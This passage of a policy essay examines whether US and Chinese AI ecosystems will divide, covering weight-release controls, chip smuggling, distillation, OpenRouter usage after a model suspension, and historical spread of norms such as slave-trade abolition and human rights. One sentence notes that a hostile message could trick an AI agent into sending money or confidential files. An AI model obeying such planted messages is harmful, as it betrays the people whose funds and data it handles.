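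Part of the difference comes from how the two countries' companies sell AI. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, so the government could only control access to the service. Leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs, and each release gives away technology that the state would like to protect. The governments also feared different things. A hostile agency can do harm with a hacking model without having its weights, so a government worried about hacking has to control use of the model. A government can allow that use if its main worry is losing technology to foreign competitors, though they will still get some of the technology through distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers.

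Control over possession is also far easier to enforce than control over use, because the state has to check a few dozen developers rather than every user, but it must do so before the transfer. Control over use is easier to reverse, since a government can impose it in an afternoon and withdraw it 18 days later.

The Chinese design looks more open to foreigners but may turn out to be less useful to them. It leaves the API and the app available, but both send users' words to a Chinese company that can change or end the service. Italy's privacy authority objected to this form of access, and Australia removed it from its officials' devices. Those governments have tolerated Chinese weights running on machines outside China, but the draft would require licences for future weights of that kind. If the ministry began refusing the automatic licences, an Australian agency that wanted the newest Chinese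 model could not use the app, which its own government bans, or get the weights, which China's government would be withholding.

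## Whether separate AI ecosystems would stay separate

Access controls keep AI ecosystems apart only while they stop most of what people on the other side want. The economist Alicia García-Herrero argued in Caixin Global in September 2026 that governments can do this for some layers of the AI stack but not for others. Her argument has four steps:

1. A layer stays divided only if a few actors control it and can see what crosses the border.
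2. Advanced chips, the machines that make them and high-speed memory meet this condition.
3. Model capabilities do not, because nobody can recall published weights and distillation leaves almost no trace.
4. Hardware will therefore split between the United States and China, while software stays porous.

She considers this asymmetric split the worst of both worlds because countries would pay for two sets of chips, standards and data centres, and neither side would get the security it wanted.

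### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, suggests that advanced chips are hard to control, even though they should be the easiest part of AI to control because only a few factories can make them. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Over the next eight months, more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed, according to shipping records cited in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg also found later imports, worth $787 million.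 Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

These records don't prove that the chips reached China. A Chinese company could rent chips in South-East Asia without moving them, and American rules did not restrict much of that business until November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba from its base in Singapore.

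Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025, according to *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so even specialists can't count these chips precisely. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the $800 million would have bought about 16,000 chips, or roughly 5 per cent of the low estimate. Megaspeed's later imports would then be a small part of the total.

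Even the low estimate of 290,000 chips is a lot of computing power. If one developer had them all in one place and each sustained 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it could repeat China's largest training run so far in about two and a half days. In practice, many companies share the chips and also use them for other work. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power compared with American ones. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off access to it.

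Export controls might also work better if they were enforced with more effort. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, according to the New York Times investigation. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, and the American government has tightened its rules since the Megaspeed scandal. Part of the leakage came from poor checking, which a government can fix if it is willing to let its chipmakers lose sales.

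China's own chips are a slower threat to American control. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) cite analysts who think China is probably five to ten years from making the design software or the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines it needs for independence. But Chinese companies can make chips near the cutting edge with an older kind of machine by patterning the same layer several times. This costs more and causes more errors, but some American experts think it could yield millions of advanced chips, according to an Economist article in The Nightly.

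Smuggling and domestic production both weaken American control, but smuggling works against separation while domestic production adds to it. A developer with smuggled Nvidia chips still writes code for Nvidia's software and waits for its next product. One that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code, and then has less reason to go back. García-Herrero accepts that China might master advanced lithography, and thinks this would remove the American chokepoint and divide hardware further. Her second step therefore makes a stronger case that hardware will divide than that the United States can decide who gets chips.

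### What distillation can carry across

Distillation is easier to detect than García-Herrero allows, at least for the company whose model is being copied. That company can see the requests, and millions of systematic questions from one customer look different from ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Proving where a finished model got its abilities is harder. A phrase typical of Claude in another model's output might have come from deliberate copying or from ordinary web pages that contain Claude's answers.

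Americans and Chinese disagree about how much these exchanges matter. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Chinese developers as free riders whom the United States should stop. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) replies that chip shortages forced them to find more efficient designs. Both explanations could be true of the same model. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they totaled 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the Swiss team used to train Apertus. That is far too little to pretrain a frontier model, but it could be valuable in post-training.

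DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to a June report in Fortune (2026). A gap like this could come from copying the leading American models or from having fewer chips, so it doesn't show how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. The models that American companies now keep from the public offer a better test, because nobody can distil a model without access to its answers. If Chinese models match those models' abilities within a few months anyway, distillation can't be the main reason they keep up.

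American companies could slow distillation by checking customers' identities more carefully and limiting suspicious use. They would lose some legitimate sales, and a determined rival could still buy answers through someone else. As long as companies sell frontier models to the public, some of their capabilities will spread across any border.

### Where users went after the June suspension

Foreigners' use of Chinese models is easiest to see on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 prompted businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology. OpenRouter's figures for that month show a smaller effect than the article suggests.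 The last two columns are calculated from the shares and the total.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens, trillions | Anthropic's share | Share of Zhipu's GLM | Anthropic's tokens, trillions | GLM's tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 5.6 | 2.1 |

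Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off on 12 June. Anthropic's share then fell, but at the end of the month developers were still sending its models more tokens than before the release. GLM gained 2.1 trillion tokens, more than five times what Anthropic lost after its best week, so most of that gain probably came from other models or new use. Zhipu also published the weights of GLM-5.2 in the week of 16 June, and a good free model would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

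Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter. Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that figure in February. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* instead says Chinese open models grew from a small fraction in March to more than half by July. Forkast put the Chinese models' share at 46.4 per cent after the suspension and the American models' share at 35.7 per cent. The first two accounts can't both be right if they measure the same thing, but in both the rise began well before June.

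Price better explains most of it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, while Fable 5 cost $50. By Forkast's figures, Chinese models accounted for 57 per cent of the combined Chinese and American tokens on OpenRouter. If every Chinese token had been billed at V4 Pro's price and every American token at Fable 5's, Chinese models would have received only 8 per cent of the spending. Their real share is higher because most American models cost less than Fable 5, but token counts still greatly overstate how much business has moved. Asplund reports that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as cheap models spread.

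OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service designed for switching. A European bank or an Indian telephone company with a yearly contract, trained staff and approved software can't change models as quickly. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries diversify their suppliers and insist on portability, the ability to move work from one supplier to another. The later suspension made that advice more persuasive. But Indian companies that turn to Chinese models for safety take on another risk. Shivam reports that China's draft leaves them uncertain about future releases and commercial use. In Europe, the companies that met in Paris in December called for new European suppliers, which will take years to build.

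Developers in poorer countries also choose models for practical reasons. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) lists affordability, access and agency as the considerations for African developers. A developer with these priorities may well use a Chinese model on an American cloud. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. If businesses accept that view, the Chinese and American ecosystems will overlap most in third countries.

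### If developers stopped releasing weights

García-Herrero's third step is weaker than it looks, because a model that nobody can recall still becomes less useful as it ages. Open-weight models are now about four months behind the frontier. If every developer stopped publishing them, the lag would reach 28 months after two years. If the frontier kept advancing at its current pace of 14 ECI points a year, the gap would then be about 33 points, twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

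China's draft rules would let its government block future releases, and they would cover more models as developers build larger systems. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold of two trillion. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for technology already public gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect.

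Financial pressure may lead Chinese developers to stop releasing their weights before the law makes them stop. They are fighting a price war, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen by 91 and 85 per cent from their highs this year, according to the Hindustan Times article. A company in that position has good reason to stop giving away its best product, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. But these companies won foreign users by releasing their weights openly. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes the Chinese offer as a chance for countries to build on Chinese weights at home instead of depending on American companies. That offer would be much less appealing if the companies stopped releasing new weights.

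Chinese developers alone could not end the supply of open models. *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, observes that Nvidia and Microsoft support open models because they sell the chips and cloud services that run them. The newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese models as unstoppable, but the commercial reasoning is sound. The lag will stay short as long as one company keeps publishing open models near the frontier. Fewer companies will be able to afford that as training costs rise, and the Austrian research institute oiip calls the speed at which open models catch up an equaliser only "for now".

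A halt in model releases would separate countries in military and security work long before it affected schools and tax offices. A tax office could answer citizens' questions in 2030 with a model from 2026, provided it kept the facts up to date, but a cyber-defence team probably could not rely on one that old.

Governments can also restrict the use of weights that are already public. García-Herrero objects that this would mean policing every developer and company. But a government that mainly wants to keep foreign models out of banks and hospitals needs to supervise only a few thousand organisations, which generally obey the law. Semafor reports that the United States is threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Such threats could deter large Western customers, though amateurs could still download the models. A country without enough chips can also download a two-trillion-parameter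 model but be unable to run it for many people.

People take their know-how with them when they move abroad, and a state can restrict their movement only by doing itself serious harm. The Hindustan Times article describes Chinese founders setting up in Singapore to reach American investors, and cites reports that China has extended travel restrictions on AI researchers to their relatives. Such restrictions may keep some experts at home, but new arrivals in Singapore cited them as a reason not to return to China.

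### What the internet suggests

García-Herrero points out that national filters and data rules divided the internet at the surface, while its technical base stayed shared. China's filter blocks foreign sites, but Chinese networks still use the Internet Protocol, the common rules for addressing and delivering data, so a factory in Shenzhen can email a customer in Hamburg.

Her explanation is that a network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and splitting a large network in half removes about half of them. An unequal split hurts the smaller side more. If a bloc with a fifth of the users leaves, its members lose contact with four-fifths of the network, while everyone else loses contact with only a fifth. This arithmetic overstates the loss, since most people never want to contact most others, but it explains why a small country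 would be unlikely to invent its own protocol.

This incentive to stay connected is much weaker for AI models. A Finn gets the same help with a contract from a model with ten million users as from one with a billion. Scale matters indirectly, because more customers can share the cost of training and more developers will write tools for a popular system. But the American and Chinese ecosystems may both be large enough to get most of those benefits, so AI could divide more deeply than the internet.

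Internet filtering can also work even when many people could get past it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then temporarily encouraged some of the students to visit such sites. Many of these students had evidently not known how much they would value foreign news, since they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. Their political knowledge and attitudes also changed.

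If people behave in the same way with AI, engineers will keep exchanging models and methods across borders while most citizens use whatever model comes with their phones. So the software layer can be as porous as García-Herrero describes even if the public rarely sees a foreign model's answers. For example, a Chinese company might learn from an American model, then train its own version to follow Chinese rules before releasing it.

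A sudden barrier can have the opposite effect. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users sought ways round the filter because they were losing a service they already used, and then joined other blocked services, including Twitter. The June suspension was more like the Instagram block than like long-standing censorship, because it took away a service that businesses had just begun to use. A government that wanted a lasting division would do better to block foreign services before people started using them.

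### When AI agents have to deal with one another

AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could create an incentive to keep AI ecosystems connected, somewhat like the one that keeps the internet connected. For a Brazilian exporter's agent to negotiate with a Chinese buyer's agent, the two have to find each other, establish whom each represents, understand the offer and arrange payment. An agent that can do business with every company in the world is worth more to its owner than one limited to a single bloc.

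This requires common protocols but not a common model. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and in 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other. Any developer can implement either one. Two agents could use the same protocol to agree on a shipment of soya while giving their owners different advice about marriage or politics. The most likely result is similar to today's internet, with shared rules for exchanging messages and national control over much of the content.

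Governments would have stronger reasons to police agents than web pages, because a hostile message might trick an agent into sending money or confidential files, while a false web page only misleads its reader. States could require foreign agents to identify themselves and pass through approved gateways, much as banks use recognised channels for international payments. Trade would continue, but each government could cut the connection at its gateways.

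A network's value doesn't protect all its members from being excluded. In March 2022 the European Union cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for payments between banks, and accepted some harm to its own trade. Other members could do without those banks more easily than the banks could do without SWIFT. AI agents from a few small countries might be as easy to exclude. Excluding China's or America's agents would harm the rest of the world far more, and both states could offer their partners an alternative network.

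## How universal ethical standards spread, and whether AI would follow

AI agents from rival blocs could use the same payment protocol without sharing any values. Ethical standards usually spread less easily than technical ones, but a few have reached almost every country. In 1800 slavery was lawful in much of the world, and today no state recognises a legal right to own another person. If ethical standards can spread this widely, AI systems built in different cultures might eventually follow the same ones, whoever controls them.

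A universal ethical standard is a rule meant to bind everyone, whatever their culture. People can assert such a standard before it is widely accepted. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) cites a 1789 petition in which 769 Sheffield cutlers called for an end to the slave trade because it was inhuman, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Every major slave-trading state still permitted the trade at the time.

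Acceptance can also mean that states write a standard into their laws and treaties, that people believe it is right, or that they follow it in practice. These can happen at different times. Most people in eighteenth-century Britain thought slavery immoral, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s, and British ships dominated the slave trade. Mauritania has outlawed slavery, but the practice continues there.

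### Britain and the slave trade

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in early 1807. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half the world's sugar with slave labour. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to free slaves in the colonies gradually and pay their owners £20 million. The slaves gained full freedom in 1838, after another round of petitions.

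Other countries took over the business. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic every decade. In peacetime Britain could lawfully stop a foreign ship only if the country whose flag it flew had consented, so British diplomats spent decades asking for treaties with three provisions:

- a right for each navy to search the other country's merchant ships;
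- mixed courts, with judges from both countries, to try the ships they seized;
- power to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it had no slaves on board.

Most governments agreed in principle to end the slave trade but resisted these terms. When one gave in, slavers switched to the flag of a country that hadn't, often the United States.

Britain then turned to force. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year. Britain was more careful with stronger countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag but backed down, and the United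 States agreed to mutual search only in 1862. Cuba, the last large importer, banned imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 British people died, mainly of disease, and the economic cost averaged 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. The second figure consists mostly of business that Britain gave up:

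| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |

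These items add up to 1.95. The sum matches the published total if we leave out exports to West Africa, which may have been excluded because they overlap with supplies to slave traders. The direct cost of suppression is less than 3 per cent of either total. The largest item is money that Britain would have made by continuing to sell people, and its size depends on a guess about how the trade would have grown. The estimate is still good evidence against the view that abolition was secretly profitable.

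The campaigners' motives were less universal than their cause. Most of the core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of the same corruption, for which they believed God would punish England. Foreign activists had almost no influence on them. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the main parties were so evenly matched that neither could risk losing their support.

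Conviction mattered too. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Gwee and Tan, who found that in parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. This is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's account, since conviction can explain how individual members voted, while the balance between the parties explains why a minority's conviction became policy.

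Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives law a larger part in the success and regards treaties enforced by international and national courts as essential to the effort. The mixed courts freed almost 80,000 people, less than 4 per cent of the 2.1 million whom slavers shipped between 1811 and 1850, though they may also have deterred some voyages. Slavers could easily change flags, which suggests that the treaties could not end the trade until they covered nearly every flag, and Britain used force or threats to get some of the last signatures. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the campaign as a model and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. British force also served other ends. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861 partly in the name of suppressing the slave trade, and kept it for almost a century.

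### From abolition to prohibition

Slavery continued after the Atlantic slave trade ended. Cuba abolished it in 1886 and Brazil in 1888. *Otroctví v Perském zálivu*, a study of slavery in the Persian Gulf, dates abolition to 1937 in Bahrain, 1949 in Kuwait, 1952 in Qatar, 1962 in Saudi Arabia, 1963 in what is now the United Arab Emirates and 1970 in Oman. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981, 174 years after Britain banned the slave trade.

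A French decree forbade slavery in Mauritania in 1905, but colonial officials tolerated it. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make it a crime to keep a slave. Parliament made it one in August 2007, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Mauritania makes slavery a criminal offence* (2007). Parliament passed another law in 2015, but Arab Reform Initiative's *Ending Hereditary Slavery in Mauritania* reports that the authorities still rarely enforce the ban.

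Mauritania is an extreme case of a common gap between abolishing slavery and making it a crime. *Antislavery in domestic legislation* (Schwarz and Allain, 2021) found no criminal provision against slavery or the slave trade in the laws of 94 of the 193 United Nations members. Abolition removes the laws that let one person own another, but it does not by itself make it a crime to treat a person as property. In many of those 94 countries a slaveholder could still be charged with kidnapping or assault, so the finding does not mean that half the world permits slavery. It does show that fewer countries have written the standard into law than people usually assume.

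### A list of rights without a reason

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an attempt to settle a universal text in less than two years. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed scholars and public figures to find out whether different traditions could agree on one. Mohandas Gandhi replied that rights came from doing one's duty well. The Chinese philosopher Chung-shu Lo wrote that classical Chinese thought had no word for "rights" but had long recognised people's right to rebel against a bad ruler. UNESCO's experts concluded that agreement was possible. The inquiry is weak evidence for this, because most replies came from Europe and North America and the drafting commission made little use of them.

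Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, introduced the published replies. He recalled supporters of opposed ideologies who had settled on a list of rights and said, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". The drafters likewise left out contested reasons. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, helped keep God and nature out of the article that says all human beings are born free and equal, so a Confucian, a Catholic and an atheist could each supply their own reason. But leaving out the reasons leads to disagreement in hard cases, because the reason for a rule helps decide how far it extends. People who agree on a right to life disagree about abortion because they have different reasons for supporting that right.

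In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association objected to the idea of a universal declaration of human rights. In a statement drafted mainly by Melville Herskovits, the board asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone without merely restating the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that standards are relative to the culture that produces them. By that reasoning no outsider could condemn a caste system, and other anthropologists soon raised similar objections. The association reversed its position in 1999 and endorsed human rights.

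On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions and two members absent. The Soviet Union abstained with five other communist states, as did South Africa, which was building apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which objected to the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister defended that freedom as consistent with the Quran, so Muslim-majority countries were divided on the issue. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because they were still under colonial rule.

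Turning the declaration into binding law took until 1966 and required two treaties. The United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China has ratified only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

The argument about culture returned in 1993, when the United Nations was preparing a world conference on human rights. Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal but said states must consider them while bearing in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Asian campaign groups meeting in the same city rejected culture as an excuse for abuses. In June, 171 states at the conference in Vienna reused the Bangkok phrase but reversed its emphasis. They agreed that states should bear the particularities in mind but have a duty to protect all human rights, whatever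 their political, economic and cultural systems. Each side could quote the part of that sentence it preferred, and China accepted both the Bangkok and Vienna texts.

Human rights law gives countries a common text, but nobody can enforce all of it everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against 46 states, but United Nations committees can mostly only criticise, and there is no world court where citizens can sue their own governments.

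### Persuasion, imitation and force

The most influential account of how such standards spread comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. In 1998 they described a "life cycle" of norms with three stages:

1. Campaigners persuade a first group of states to adopt a new standard.
2. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly, because their leaders want legitimacy, esteem and the sense of belonging to a respectable group. Finnemore and Sikkink call this rush a "norm cascade".
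3. People eventually take the standard for granted and stop debating it.

Votes for women fit this pattern. The first American women's rights convention met in 1848, and it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote. Another 48 did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own campaigners, while some later ones acted with hardly any. The pioneers included New Zealand and Finland, which lacked the power to make other countries follow. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the cascade rarely begins before a third of countries have adopted the standard, and that some countries matter more than others because the standard can't achieve its purpose without them. They admit they have no theory of why it begins when it does.

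The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues give persuasion a smaller role. According to their world society theory, governments copy a shared model of what a modern state should look like. Meyer's group wrote in 1997 that if an unknown island society were discovered tomorrow, it would soon have ministries, schools, a census and official commitments to citizens' rights, whatever its people had believed before. States that adopt a standard because it is part of the model often do little to apply it. Meyer calls this gap between policy and practice decoupling, and laws such as Mauritania's are an example.

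Coercion is the simplest explanation, and it fits Brazil in 1850 better than either of the others. It also accounts for some adoptions that look like imitation, such as Japan giving women the vote in 1945 under American occupation. But coercion alone does not explain why abolition lasted. After Britain lost its empire, none of the countries it had pressed into abolition made slavery legal again.

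These accounts are difficult to test against one another because each can explain the same pattern of a few early adopters followed by a rush. Different mechanisms may also operate at different stages. In the Atlantic, Britain turned against slavery out of conviction, and Brazil did so under force. By the time Oman abolished slavery in 1970, a state that kept it looked outdated.

A bad standard can spread through any of the three mechanisms. Compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials considered unfit began in Indiana in 1907 and spread to dozens of American states, then to Denmark, Germany and Sweden by 1934, with the support of respected scientists. Other standards were adopted on paper but failed in practice, such as the 1928 pact renouncing war, which Germany, Italy and Japan were among the first states to sign. A list of only abolition, women's suffrage and human rights is therefore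 too hopeful, because it leaves out harmful standards that spread and standards that failed.

### Whether treaties change conduct

States' reasons for signing a standard matter because its wording may not change their conduct. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the law professor Oona Hathaway, compared 166 countries over several decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties often had better records than those that hadn't. But after Hathaway allowed for differences such as wealth and democracy, ratification was not reliably associated with better conduct and was sometimes associated with worse. She suggested that governments get credit for ratifying while almost nobody checks what they do next, so ratifying can relieve the pressure on them to change.

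Abuse is hard to measure, which weakens all such research. Suppose a country's police torture 100 people a year and monitors discover half the cases. If the police later torture 60 people a year and monitors discover 90 per cent of the cases, the recorded total rises from 50 to 54 although torture has fallen by 40 per cent. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter. When he corrected for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time. His later work found a positive link between ratification and conduct.

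In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons studied how human rights treaties affect politics within countries. A ratified treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give people something to rely on in court and encourage them to organise. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. Stable democracies had less to gain, and people in firm dictatorships had no independent courts to use and little freedom to organise. Because countries choose whether to ratify, it is hard to tell whether a treaty caused an improvement or the government already intended it. Even so, Simmons's account explains why the average effect could be close to zero while the effect in some countries is considerable.

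The evidence from slavery law is mixed. Schwarz and Allain found that ratifying the relevant treaties did not make a state significantly more likely to have criminal laws against exploitation. States generally neglected to pass such laws, except against human trafficking, which 185 of 193 states had made a crime even though the main treaty dates only from 2000. Many governments wanted trafficking laws anyway to control migration, and since 2001 the United States has graded every country's efforts and can withhold some aid from those with the lowest grade. The trafficking treaty, backed by a powerful state, spread much faster than older treaties that nobody was pressing.

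### The analogy with AI

The case for expecting AI to follow the same path has four premises:

1. Some ethical standards have spread to nearly every state despite deep cultural differences.
2. The forces that spread them also act on the states and companies that control AI.
3. Those states and companies make their AI systems observe the standards they adopt.
4. The systems go on observing them.

The history supports the first premise for the wording of ethical standards, but much less for their practice. It also gives an idea of how long practice takes to change. Abolition took 174 years to become law in every country, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

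The best evidence for the second premise is that published principles for AI already overlap. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency appeared in 73, and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. The documents differed over what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. Most came from rich countries, and none came from an individual African or South American country. Some of the overlap may be imitation, since a company that writes an ethics policy will probably look at other companies' policies first.

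In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Abolition and human rights took far longer to gain that many formal supporters. But the text is not binding. The United States, which wasn't a member at the time, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. China adopted the recommendation, which says that states and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

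By Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb, a norm reaches its tipping point once a third of the world's states, or 64, adopt it, so the recommendation passed that point immediately. The rule is a poor guide here because most of the signatories don't build advanced AI. The standard can't succeed without the United States and China.

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that a human-rights text can provide common ground by itself. Some cultures put the community before the individual and give individual privacy less weight, and governments may resist foreign rules as a new form of colonialism. Shared words can also hide disagreement, and he cites work showing that people have used "dignity" both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Coeckelbergh rejects the view that anything goes, and wants people from different cultures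 to find common principles through dialogue and interpret them differently. He concedes that this is unlikely to succeed while governments treat AI as a contest between nations.

Other pressures on AI developers don't depend on dialogue. Eileen Donahoe, in Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Creating a Single Vision for AI Across All the World's Borders* (2019), proposed building global rules on existing human-rights law. At the same conference, Michael Kratsios, then the American government's chief technology officer, argued that whoever wins the market will spread its values with its products. Market competition is probably faster, but it spreads the winner's values, good or bad. Surveillance has spread this way. A 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies supplied surveillance AI in 63 countries and American companies in 32.

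Force seems a less promising way to spread ethical standards now than it was in 1850. Britain could coerce Brazil then, but not the United States. Today, neither America nor China could attack the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Either could put pressure on countries that depend on its chips or models, so coercion would tend to produce common standards within each bloc rather than between the two.

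The third premise is technically easier to satisfy for AI than it was for slavery. The British government had to change the conduct of thousands of planters and ship's captains, many of whom evaded the law. A developer can train a standard into one model that serves hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders can also test the result more easily than they can inspect a prison. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted the political requests that the Chinese and American models refused.

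What the premise lacks is somebody with both the power and the will to insist. The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that rules for AI serve human rights only if the authority behind them meets three conditions. It must be able to enforce rules on developers, have advanced AI within its jurisdiction, and be committed to rights even when they are inconvenient. In his view each of the main powers meets at most two:

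| | Can enforce rules | Has advanced AI | Committed to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Weakly | Yes | With serious gaps |
| European Union | Partly, through access to its market | Very little | Most of the three |

Risse adds that human-rights law is available and that all three have ratified it, though the United States and China have each ratified only one of the two main treaties. His broader point still holds. China has detailed data protection laws, for instance, but they give way to "national security" and "social stability", and police in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and automated risk scores against the Uyghurs. A Chinese developer can follow all of its government's rules without following the UNESCO text that the same government adopted.

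AI differs most from a human society on the fourth premise. Once millions of people believe that slavery is wrong, a government can't change their minds by decree. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, but the people of Saint-Domingue, who had already freed themselves, defeated his army and founded Haiti. A company can change a model's values overnight without persuading anyone, as xAI did by changing Grok's system instructions. This would let a good standard spread quickly, but the company could remove it just as fast. Open weights offer some protection because users can keep the old version, though it would become outdated.

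A firewall weakens the analogy further. Persuasion and esteem worked because people could learn how others lived and compare that with how their own government behaved. Behind a firewall, the public may get only the information the approved system provides. Simmons found that treaties help most where citizens can organise and go to court. Citizens who want to rely on such a treaty may soon ask an AI system how to draft a petition. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly refused to help with lawful political activity in China. If the official systems do the same, they obstruct the process that put earlier standards into practice.

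Firewalls would not necessarily stop states from agreeing on AI rules out of fear. Coeckelbergh suggests that states might accept a few global rules to avoid a conflict that would leave them all worse off, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would accept a government to escape a war of all against all. Rivals would not need to share a morality to agree on these minimal rules, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying, which is the same reason Britain insisted on searching ships.

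## Which arrangement would be better

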